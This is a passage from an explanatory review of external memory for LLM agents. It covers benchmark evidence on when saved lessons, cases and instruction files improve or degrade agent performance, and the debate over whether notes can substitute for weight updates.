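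Even Claude's smaller gains, on AIME and GPQA, are uncertain. With 133 AIME questions and 198 GPQA questions, chance alone could produce gaps of about 11 and 9 points, respectively, if the runs were independent samples. Claude's 41-point gain on equations and GPT-4o's 80-point gain on the Game of 24 are far too large to be explained by chance.

These large gains came from saved programs. Early in the Game of 24 puzzles, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tried every combination of numbers and operations, and reused it on many later puzzles. This was real reuse because the numbers changed each time, but the puzzles all had the same structure. Claude kept doing the arithmetic without a program and hardly improved.

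Using the store also took more computation. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, Claude averaged 494 tokens per question with an empty store and 1,831 with the version that had no retrieval. Suzgun and colleagues also had the agent with an empty store answer each question three times and took the most common answer, which would use about 1,480 tokens. It scored 33.3 per cent, against 50.0 per cent for the agent with the store. The two agents used roughly similar amounts of computation in this comparison, but their scores differ by only five questions, and voting is only one way to use extra computation.

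Smaller models gained less, apparently because they produced too few correct solutions to save. DeepSeek R1 and o1, which reason at length before answering, showed little or inconsistent improvement. Their solutions were too wordy to make good entries.

### What do failed attempts add?

A record of a failure can help an agent avoid repeating a mistake, but only if it explains what went wrong. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes lessons from both successes and failures. After each attempt, a language model judges whether it succeeded, then writes down either why the strategy worked or what caused the failure and how to prevent it. The model writes up to three lessons per attempt and is instructed not to mention particular websites or requests.

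For a new task, the harness uses embeddings to find the most similar earlier task and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions. In one task, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without lessons, it looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With lessons, it followed a saved hint to go through the full order history and found the right date.

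Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on 684 of WebArena's website tasks and on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Each run started with an empty store, and nobody gave the agent the correct answers.

| Test | Model | Solved without lessons | Solved with lessons | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 9.7 → 8.3 |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 8.8 → 7.4 |
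| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 8.0 → 7.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% | 30.3 → 27.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | 21.1 → 19.8 |

The two Gemini gains on WebArena are unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain any one of the other three gains, but all five results are improvements. Most of the paper's contributors worked at Google, so the Gemini results are the company's own figures for its models.

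The form of the saved material affected the results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, an agent that saved raw records of its attempts solved 42.1 per cent of the tasks, and one that saved routines from successful attempts solved 44.1 per cent. Both used the same retrieval method as the agent that saved lessons, so the differences in their results are probably due to what each agent saved.

On the 187 shopping tasks, lessons from successes alone raised the success rate from 39.0 to 46.5 per cent. Adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7 per cent, a gain of six more tasks. But the rate fell to 44.4 per cent when the harness retrieved the lessons from four earlier tasks instead of one.

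In this case, the lessons raised total token use by only 4.3 per cent. An agent without them used about 50,800 tokens per task. With them, the agent's own work fell to about 49,300 tokens because it took fewer steps, but judging the attempts and writing the lessons added about 3,700.

Extra attempts were a less efficient use of computation than lessons. When Gemini 2.5 Flash made five attempts at each shopping task without lessons and a model picked the best, the success rate rose only from 39.0 to 42.2 per cent. A single attempt with lessons succeeded on 49.7 per cent of the tasks. But at least one of the five attempts without lessons succeeded on 52.4 per cent of the tasks, so a better way of picking the right attempt would have brought the two success rates much closer.

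The two approaches also work together. When the system compared five attempts at the same task before writing its lessons, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate across WebArena rose from 48.8 to 51.8 per cent. That rate is based on one attempt per task, but the agent still had to make all five attempts to produce the lessons.

### Does the agent need to know whether it succeeded?

The judge in *ReasoningBank* can mislabel many attempts without making the saved experience much less useful. It labelled 72.7 per cent of the shopping attempts correctly. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with simulated judges that were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, the agent's success rate barely changed, though it was highest with perfect labels.

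Knowing the outcome matters more in tasks where mistakes have no visible effect. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ACE, a system that keeps its lessons as a list of short entries. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent. One model call attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so the model never has to rewrite the whole text and risk losing most of it.

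In one set of experiments, ACE built its list from training tasks and then attempted different test tasks. The model that drew the lessons was given the correct answers to the training tasks in some of these experiments but not others. Every call used DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Test | No list | List built with correct answers | List built without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld: operating simulated apps with code | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
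| Formula: financial calculations | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| FiNER: labelling items in financial documents | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |

In AppWorld, seeing whether its code ran or failed helped the agent nearly as much as having the correct answers. In FiNER, the model must choose one of 139 labels, and a wrong choice produces no error message. ACE's list hardly helped there without the correct answers. When ACE updated the list during the FiNER test itself, the score rose 6.0 points with the correct answers and fell 3.4 points without them.

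ACE's largest reported gain, 17.1 points on AppWorld, comes from an agent that filled its list from training tasks and kept updating it during the test. When the agent started the test with an empty list, it gained 13.7 points. Both figures compare ACE with a plain agent that used less computation, so the extra computation could account for part of each gain.

Building the AppWorld list took 357 trial runs and about 2.6 hours. GEPA, a method that repeatedly improves a single prompt, took 1,434 runs and about 15 hours. ACE's longer list adds text to every later task, but in Zhang and colleagues' test with GPT-5.1, the discount for repeated input cut input costs by 82.6 per cent.

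*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (January 2026), a follow-up, also improves the instructions an agent uses to build such material. It reports that its method reached higher accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs, but this was accuracy on the training tasks.

### Learning which cases to retrieve

An agent can also save whole cases and learn from experience which are worth retrieving. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent in which GPT-4.1 plans the work and another OpenAI model carries it out with web search and other tools. After each task, the harness saves the task, the plan and whether the attempt succeeded, keeping failures as warnings.

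The simpler version retrieves the cases whose tasks are most similar by embedding. The other version trains a small neural network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *c*), the probability that the agent will succeed at task *s* if it sees case *c*. After an attempt, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -r \log Q(s, c; \theta) - (1 - r) \log\bigl(1 - Q(s, c; \theta)\bigr),$$

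where *r* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the network had estimated a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 after a success and 1.61 after a failure, so an overconfident estimate leads to a large correction. For the next task, the harness retrieves the cases with the highest estimates.

This can separate useful cases from merely similar ones. A case about another supplier's price list may best match a new list but repeatedly lead the agent to use the wrong date order. As failures accumulate, the case's estimate falls, and the agent can use a less similar case instead. *Memento* therefore needs data on which attempts succeeded, since *r* is its only training signal.

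The estimate is a flawed measure of usefulness because it predicts success with a case, not the improvement over working without one. A useless case can score well if the harness has retrieved it mostly for easy tasks. The agent may also see several cases at once, which makes it harder to tell which helped.

*Memento* scored 87.9 per cent on the public questions of GAIA, a test of web browsing and tool use, counting a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. It scored 79.4 per cent on GAIA's hidden questions. Both scores are for the planner, tools and memory together.

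Zhou and colleagues tested the memory's contribution by disabling the saved cases and keeping the rest of the agent. The cases raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on tasks from a different distribution than the one the cases came from. This is some of the better evidence for transfer, although the new tasks were still questions with definite answers that the agent could research with the same tools. The language models' weights stay fixed, but the learned version trains the network that retrieves cases, so it doesn't rely on the saved cases alone.

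### Remembering a conversation and reusing experience

Benchmarks such as LoCoMo test whether an agent can answer questions about its saved conversations. A store can score well on them by returning the right passage, even if nothing in it would help the agent do a job better. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a quadratic equation. An agent that remembers the conversation can repeat the solutions it found last week, but to solve a new equation it has to remember that the quadratic formula worked.

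Ding and colleagues point out that consolidation may delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, yet leave a summary that still scores well on recall tests overall.

*Evo-Memory* turns existing benchmarks into sequences of tasks. The agent retrieves from its store, attempts a task, learns whether it was right and updates the store before the next task. Wei and colleagues compared more than ten methods this way. Four of the benchmarks require many steps in simulated environments, where the agent uses text commands to do things like household chores or science experiments. The table gives the average success rate of some of the methods across these four benchmarks.

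| Method | What it carries between tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | Nothing | 27% | 24% |
| ReAct | No saved lessons; the agent reasons before each action | 32% | 57% |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 31% | 50% |
| ExpRAG | Earlier attempts, which it retrieves by similarity | 46% | 63% |
| ReMem | Earlier attempts, which the agent sorts and prunes as it works | 50% | 78% |

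With Claude, ReMem scored 54 points higher than the plain baseline, but ReAct is the fairer comparison because it also reasons before acting. ReMem beat ReAct by 21 points with Claude and 18 with Gemini. In the household tasks, ReMem took 11.5 steps, compared with 22.6 for an agent that simply kept its history. But ReMem may reason and edit its store several times before each action, so fewer steps don't necessarily mean less computation.

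A memory system can score well on recall without improving an agent's later work. Mem0 answered 80 per cent of LoCoMo's questions correctly in the test by Fu and colleagues, but here it did slightly worse than ReAct with both models. The two studies used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but these tasks clearly required something other than facts from earlier conversations.

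The gains were much smaller on tests that need only one answer, such as mathematics and science questions. With Claude, the average score rose from 0.54 for the baseline to 0.59 with ExpRAG and 0.58 with ReMem. With Gemini, it rose from 0.59 to 0.60 with ExpRAG and 0.65 with ReMem. Most of the other methods stayed within a few hundredths of the baseline.

The order of the tasks also affects the result. In two of the simulated environments, ExpRAG's success rate with Claude was 57 per cent when the tasks went from easy to hard and 69 per cent when they went from hard to easy. Wei and colleagues suggest that solutions to hard tasks transfer better. A test that uses only one order can make a method look better or worse than it is.

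*Evo-Memory* builds its sequences from tasks that an agent could do separately. MemoryArena, a 2026 benchmark, instead uses tasks that span several interdependent sessions. An agent in MemoryArena may need information from an earlier session to finish a later one, so its memory store can supply missing facts as well as improve its methods.

### How far does the experience carry?

Gains tend to be larger when the tasks in a sequence resemble one another. Wei and colleagues found that the similarity of tasks within a benchmark correlated with ReMem's gain over an agent that kept its plain history, at 0.72 with Gemini and 0.56 with Claude. These correlations come from only about ten benchmarks, so the relationship could be considerably weaker or stronger, but it fits the results from the Game of 24 and the household tasks.

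There is little evidence that saved experience helps agents with unfamiliar work. *ReasoningBank* reports a clear advantage on WebArena tasks that span several websites, but there were only 29 such tasks. With the saved lessons, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved four instead of three, Gemini 2.5 Pro four instead of two, and Claude one instead of none.

Ouyang and colleagues also used Mind2Web, a collection of website tasks with a separate set for testing agents in new domains, such as an unfamiliar type of service. On these 912 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right action at 36.6 per cent of steps with lessons and 31.9 per cent without. It completed about 15 whole tasks instead of nine. But the store started empty and grew during the test, so the agent could have taken its lessons from earlier tasks in the same new domain. To measure transfer between domains, an experimenter would have to fill the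 store in one domain and test the agent in another without adding to the store.

The spreadsheet job suggests why such transfer is difficult. The note about one supplier's date order is valuable because it is specific, but that also makes it useless for checking travel claims. A lesson such as "compare row counts before and after a change" applies to more tasks, but a capable model may already do that without a note.

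### What could a fixed model with a store compute?

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proves that an external store can, in theory, remove a basic limit on a language model. A model's vocabulary and context window are both finite, so it can receive only a finite number of different inputs. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it is equivalent to a finite lookup table, which cannot solve certain simple problems for inputs of every length, such as checking whether all the brackets in a text match.

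Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to a read-write memory without changing the model's weights. He used them to simulate a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. The external memory holds the tape and the machine's current state. At each step, the surrounding software gives the model a prompt for that state, and the model's output determines what to write, which way to move along the tape and which state comes next. The machine has 15 states and two symbols, which give at most 30 combinations, so he could check that the model responded correctly to all of them.

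The result means that the system can carry out any computation if its memory holds the right contents. But Schuurmans wrote the necessary prompts himself, and the proof doesn't show that an agent could discover them from its own attempts. The proof also assumes unlimited memory and no mistakes. A model that got each step right with a probability of 0.999 would complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 37 per cent of the time.

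The Game of 24 results also show that an agent may not learn everything its store could hold. GPT-4o's program would have solved Claude's puzzles too, but Claude didn't come up with a similar method on its own.

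## When do stored notes make an agent worse?

A stored note makes an agent worse when it causes a mistake that the agent would otherwise have avoided, or when it adds more work than it saves. This can happen without any attacker. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some agents did worse with notes they had written than with none, and others improved at first and then declined as they kept updating their stores. Ordinary notes cause harm in five main ways:

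| Problem | Example from the spreadsheet job |
|---|---|
| The agent saves a wrong lesson | Its rule for duplicates deleted some valid rows, but nobody noticed, and it saved the rule as one that works |
| A true fact goes out of date | The supplier starts pricing items singly, but the note still says "per box of ten" |
| A note looks relevant but doesn't apply | The agent retrieves a note on another supplier's price list, which has a different date order |
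| Consolidation removes a needed detail | A shortened note leaves out the exception for items marked S |
| Extra text distracts the agent or adds work | Old notes call for checks that this month's file doesn't need |

### Agents copy their own mistakes

When the harness retrieves an earlier attempt at a similar task, the agent tends to imitate it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using three agents that mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another predicted a car's path, and the third identified attacks in network traffic. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's new solution resembled the stored solution. This helps if the stored solution was right, but otherwise the agent is likely to repeat the error. If the agent then saves the new attempt,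 later tasks have two bad examples to draw on.

Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples. Xiong and colleagues then varied what it could add as it worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks:

| What the agent added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
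| Attempts that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every attempt made the first two agents worse than saving nothing, by margins too large to be chance. To confirm that errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its own solutions with the correct ones. It did better immediately, and its lead over the agent that saved everything grew with time. The agents that saved nothing still had their starting examples, so the experiment shows that unchecked records can be worse than a small fixed set of examples, but not that they are worse than an empty store.

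A lesson can spread an error further than a record can. Suppose that the agent saves a bad rule, follows it on several tasks and logs what it did. If someone later deletes the rule, the agent can still infer it again from the logs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". They tested several kinds of store with three open models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds of practice, the average success rates on new tasks were:

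| What the agent had | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Saved lessons | 49.0% |
| Saved lessons and logs | 49.3% |
| Saved logs | 53.5% |
| Saved logs, with guidance that the agent often wrote from them for one task and then discarded | 59.9% |

On average, agents did better with every kind of store than with no memory, despite the paper's title. But agents with both lessons and logs did worse than agents with logs alone in seven of the nine combinations of model and test. Agents with saved lessons sometimes did worse than agents with no memory. ExpeL, an earlier system that extracts general rules from past attempts, cut Llama 4 Scout's success rate on the household tasks from 29.3 to 7.2 per cent, but raised Gemma 4's from 72.7 to 96.7 per cent.

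Wang and colleagues also compared discarding the guidance after each task with keeping it for later ones. Llama 4 Scout completed 54.7 per cent of the household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7 per cent when it kept it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was only 3.3 points. Both models also did better on the shopping tasks when they discarded the guidance. These results favour temporary guidance, but they don't prove that error reproduction caused the difference. The direct evidence for that is a correlation between flawed earlier lessons and flawed later ones.

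An agent can save false information without failing at a task. One memory system in *StaleBench* (2026) saved the note "the user is likely interested in cycling", although the user had never said so.

### Facts that change or turn out to be wrong

If a store holds both the old and the new version of a fact, a search can return the old one, because both match the question equally well. *MoM* (2026) reports a test with long lists of facts in which later entries replaced earlier ones. On the shortest lists, a system that retrieved 12 facts for each question answered 71 per cent of the single-fact questions correctly. When it also labelled the facts to show the model their order, it answered 94 per cent correctly, and the share of outdated answers fell from 37.5 to 6.3 per cent. The labels didn't help with questions that required combining several facts, where accuracy was 17 per cent without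 them and 14 per cent with them.

An agent recovers less easily from an error when the correction withdraws a fact without replacing it. For example, an agent might have a note that prices are per box. An email says they are per item, so the agent updates the note. A second email says the first was a mistake but doesn't mention boxes. The agent can restore the right answer only if it still has the old version of the note.

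*MoM* describes 140 cases of this kind. Among the cases where the system had accepted the mistaken update, it recovered the original value every time if it kept earlier values, and never if it deleted them. Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a graph, also kept the old values and marked them as invalid, but it recovered none because it had no operation for making them valid again. A store therefore needs to be able to restore old values as well as keep them.

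One change can make several notes wrong. If the supplier starts pricing items singly, the agent also has to correct the script that divides by ten and any price comparison based on its results. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes StateGraph, a system that records which facts depend on others and follows these links after a change. Without the link-following step, its F1 score for identifying affected facts at least three links away fell from 75.1 to 17.9. Adding the same step to Mem0 raised its score by 13.8 points.

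Such a system can also withdraw a conclusion that is still true because another fact supports it. StateGraph's score fell by 11.3 points when it stopped checking for other support. The full system answered only 52.0 per cent of the questions correctly on the public benchmark STALE, almost the same as an earlier system's 51.7 per cent. Finding the affected facts may therefore be easier than answering correctly afterwards.

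Outdated notes can also affect an agent's actions. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested this by planting outdated values in the memories of agents that used tools. The harm was largest in a system that combined several kinds of memory, and only that result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But the agents also failed to act on the current value in 25 of 55 cases where the harness had retrieved it and placed it in the context window.

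### How repeated rewriting damages good notes

Notes based on correct experience can still become bad if the agent keeps rewriting them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this by giving models successful attempts or correct solutions to learn from. In a simulated science environment, the agent's score peaked after about 20 updates and then declined until the test ended at 100 updates, sometimes falling below its score without memory. In online shopping, a system that saves routines scored 0.64 with routines from 8 examples. With routines from 128 examples it scored 0.20, the same as with no memory.

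One test used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. Zhang and colleagues then gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its stored lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6 per cent of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

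The perfect starting score exaggerates the drop somewhat, because the model had already solved these puzzles. In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after one round of lessons and 38.5 per cent after ten. The choice of puzzles favours the agent without memory, but it can't explain the fall of nearly 17 points between the first round and the tenth.

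Newer models also declined when they could manage their notes freely. Zhang and colleagues had four of them run in OpenCode, where they could inspect, revise and delete anything in the store:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

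The paper says all four fell to their no-memory level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its own. The test had only 50 tasks, so a ten-point difference is five tasks. The best score is also the highest of several noisy measurements, so a later score would probably be lower even if the notes hadn't deteriorated. The table supports the same conclusion as the repeated experiment with GPT-5.4, but it is weaker evidence.

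Much of the harm comes from lessons stored without the conditions under which they apply. In the household tasks, for example, a general lesson about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. In the shopping tests, one saved routine made the agent more likely to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the item, and deleting that routine raised the success rate.

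Mixing different tasks in one store makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues ran an agent through a sequence of 15 science tasks, either with notes from the current task alone or with a single store that it revised across all 15. With the single store, the agent finished 203 points behind, and overgeneral notes built up about five times as fast, according to a language model's ratings.

To locate the cause, they limited what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons:

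| How the agent updated its store | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, but could see the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but didn't edit them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, and couldn't see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original attempts and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Forbidding the model to rewrite earlier lessons raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding those lessons raised it by another 20 points. These figures suggest that seeing the earlier lessons did more harm than rewriting them, although the paper calls rewriting the most damaging step. When a model reads a flawed lesson while writing a new one, it seems to repeat the flaw, even if it leaves the old text alone. Accuracy was highest without any lessons, so the model had already lost some information when it first turned an attempt into a lesson.

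An agent can also lose information by rewriting its memory within a single task. *AMBER* (2026) examines web agents that update their memory at every step. When an agent overwrote its memory at each step, a website's message rejecting an action was still in memory in 25.6 per cent of runs after two steps and in 0.8 per cent after five. That agent repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the AMBER agent, which only added to its memory.

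### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software developers put a file called AGENTS.md in a project's repository, the folder that holds its code. The file usually describes how the code is organised, which tools to use and how to run the tests. The harness adds this text to the context window on every task. More than 60,000 public repositories have such a file, and several coding agents have a command that writes one.

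In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The tasks were 300 problems from popular Python repositories and 138 new ones from 12 smaller repositories whose developers had written their own files. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the files had no effect.

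| File, compared with none | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 300 | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Written by the model | 138 | −2.0 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 | +2.4 points | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in success rate is statistically significant, but the rise in cost from model-written files is. The developers' files did better than the model-written ones, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.038). Stronger models didn't consistently write better files for weaker ones.

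The files failed to help even though the agents followed them. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. GPT-5.2 used 22 per cent more reasoning tokens on the popular repositories when it had a model-written file. The overviews of the code didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini wasted steps searching for the instruction file and rereading it, although the full text was already in the context window.

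A model-written file contains little that the agent couldn't learn by reading the repository. In this respect it resembles the skills in SkillsBench that models wrote before attempting a task. A developer can add something the code doesn't reveal, such as a team convention. The tests measured only whether the code worked, so they would miss any benefit to style. Python is also common in training data, so a file might help more with a rarer language. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a short, specific command could still be worth including because it can prevent failed attempts.

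Gloaguen and colleagues found that extra text adds work for the agent, but they didn't show that length alone confuses it. Two other experiments suggest that length isn't the main problem. When Zhang and colleagues padded the context window to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four points. In *When Does Memory Help?*, irrelevant entries had a small effect that could have been due to chance.

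Extra text may do more harm when it contains plausible but wrong answers. In *MoM*'s test of changing facts, a model that read the entire list got only 32 per cent of the single-fact questions right on the shortest lists and none on the longest. The long lists contained many outdated versions of the facts, but their length may also have contributed to the errors.

### Which remedies work?

**Checking attempts before saving them** works if the check is reliable. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, all three agents improved when they saved only attempts that matched the correct answer, though the network agent's gain could be due to chance. When a language model judged the attempts instead, the hospital agent still improved, but the driving agent did worse than if it had saved nothing. An unreliable judge did little harm to ReasoningBank, perhaps because it saved short lessons instead of whole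 solutions for the agent to copy.

**Dates** help the model choose between versions of a fact, as the order labels in *MoM* show. An expiry date is less certain to help. It can prompt the agent to check a note again, but the fact may change before then, and the agent may not have time to check every expired note. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested models that could inspect only some of the sources behind their notes. One note stated a constraint that a newer record had withdrawn. The models often relied on the note without checking, even though the newer record was available. They made better decisions when they had a rule for choosing which notes to check, and an expiry date could serve as such a rule.

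**Keeping the original record** has the most support. On the household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54 per cent of the time without memory, 90 per cent with the original attempts, and between 58 and 79 per cent with three systems that wrote lessons from its experience without access to the correct answers. For recalling facts, *FlexA-Mem* (2026) reports that keyword search of the original history was the strongest simple method, and that model-written memories did worse than this search when there was little space in the context window. *AMA-Bench* (2026) found that many memory systems for agents did worse than giving the model its full history, and attributes this to lossy compression and retrieval by similarity.

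Original records don't always work better than notes. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68 per cent without memory, 66 per cent with records of its original attempts and 74 per cent with ACE's list of lessons. Records also take up more space as they accumulate, and they preserve the agent's mistakes. They are most useful for checking or rebuilding a note, but they also let the agent answer questions about the past. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that rewrote its notes in place scored only 42 per cent on questions about earlier values.

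Whether **selective deletion** helps also depends on how the agent's results are judged. Xiong and colleagues deleted a record if the agent had retrieved it several times and usually done badly on those tasks. When they judged results against the correct answers, deletion raised the hospital agent's accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent and the network agent's from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent. When a language model judged the results, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, apparently because the model's errors led the system to delete useful records.

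Deleting records that the agent rarely retrieved was safer. With the language model as the judge, these deletions reduced the hospital agent's store from 1,881 records to 379 and lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. This method saves space but doesn't target errors, since an agent may often retrieve a wrong record.

A system can also mark a note as invalid without deleting it. The system in *PACMI* does this for every note that depends on a changed fact. It made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the next best system, and the whole difference came from questions based on an outdated fact. But people had supplied the links between the notes, which an agent would normally have to work out for itself.

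**Declining to retrieve** notes avoids their harm completely but also gives up their benefit. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend it for model-written instruction files, since leaving the file out reduced costs with no measurable loss. The decision is harder for a mixed store, because the agent has to predict whether a note will help. Wang and colleagues came close to testing this with a selector that used past results to choose whether to show the agent the original attempts or turn them into one of three kinds of guidance. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the selector did better than choosing at random or always writing the same kind of guidance, but it could not choose to retrieve nothing.

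### When is a note worth following?

Whether a note helps depends on how well the agent would do without it. Suppose that the agent follows the note with probability *f*, and that following it gives the right result with probability *p*. If the agent doesn't follow the note, it succeeds with probability *q*. The note then changes its chance of success by

$$\bigl[f p + (1 - f)\, q\bigr] - q = f\,(p - q).$$

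This leaves out the time and tokens spent reading the note and any effect the note has on an agent that doesn't follow it. To use invented numbers, suppose the note on date order is right 90 per cent of the time and the agent follows it 80 per cent of the time. If the file gives no clue and the agent would otherwise guess, *q* is 0.5 and the note raises its chance of success by 32 percentage points. If the agent would otherwise look up the order on the supplier's website and be right 98 per cent of the time, *q* is 0.98 and the note lowers its chance of success by 6.4 percentage points.

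*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tests this difference with two sets of tasks. In one, the agent can't do better than guessing without the stored fact. In the other, a tool always supplies the current value, so a stored note can't help, and it can mislead the agent if it is outdated.

A store is therefore most likely to help when it holds information that the agent can't easily get elsewhere, such as a supplier's habits or a team's unwritten conventions. The notes also have to be right for the tasks the agent uses them on. That is more likely if something reliable has checked them, they still include the relevant conditions and dates, and the new task is the same kind as the old one. If the agent can easily look up the current answer, it should treat the note as a hint about where to look.

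Better models don't remove the problem, because they raise both *p* and *q*. In the test with OpenCode, GPT-5.5 already solved 78 per cent of the tasks without memory and never gained more than two points from its notes, while the three weaker models had best gains of between 12 and 22 points. But although weaker models have more to gain, they may also write worse notes, which could explain why ExpeL's rules helped Gemma 4 and hurt Llama 4 Scout.

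## Can an external store replace learning in the weights?

Developers can also let an agent learn by training its model on experience, which changes the weights themselves. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) covers both kinds of learning with one expression. Given a task *x*, the agent draws its response *y* from a distribution:

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \phi)$$

Here θ stands for the weights and φ for any changeable text or code around the model, such as its prompt, notes, tools or the whole harness. Hardly anyone doubts that better notes can improve *y*, but people disagree about whether changing φ is enough for continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience during use, or whether θ has to change too.

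### The case for learning in text

The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and long context windows can do the job of weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes short memories that stay in its context window, such as which language a company prefers, and detailed documents that it can open when it needs them. If the window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, 500,000 are left for memories. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about each would fill this space in

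$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}.$$

With the essay's invented and deliberately pessimistic figures, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens of memories a day would fill its 500,000-token space in 500 days. The essay predicts that by then developers will have released a better model, which can inherit the memories, shorten them and perhaps use a larger window.

This argument separates information from ability. Most of what an agent learns on the job is specific to that job, and a day's work provides too little data for reliable training. General ability improves with each new model, so the agent doesn't have to improve it between releases. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who also expects scaling up existing systems to be enough.

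Letta, the company behind the successor to MemGPT, adds practical reasons for keeping what an agent learns in notes. People can read the notes, copy them to a different model and restore an earlier version if an update goes wrong. A developer who trains the weights instead has to decide whose experience to use. A separate model for each user is expensive, while a shared one could reveal one customer's information to another. Letta sells memory systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but one of the experiments below supports its claim that notes can move between models.

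The weakest point in this case is how well models write the notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* acknowledges that current models are poor at judging what a later session will need. It suggests training them to do this, with a reward based on how well new sessions perform with the notes, minus a penalty for length. Some of these sessions would involve unrelated tasks, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. The essay's author hasn't tested the idea. In experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell as it kept revising its lessons. An agent would have to revise its memories repeatedly in this way to keep them within a fixed space.

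### The case for changing the weights

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, uses a thought experiment to argue that an external store can't replace learning in the weights. Developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. After training, they put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however many notes it wrote.

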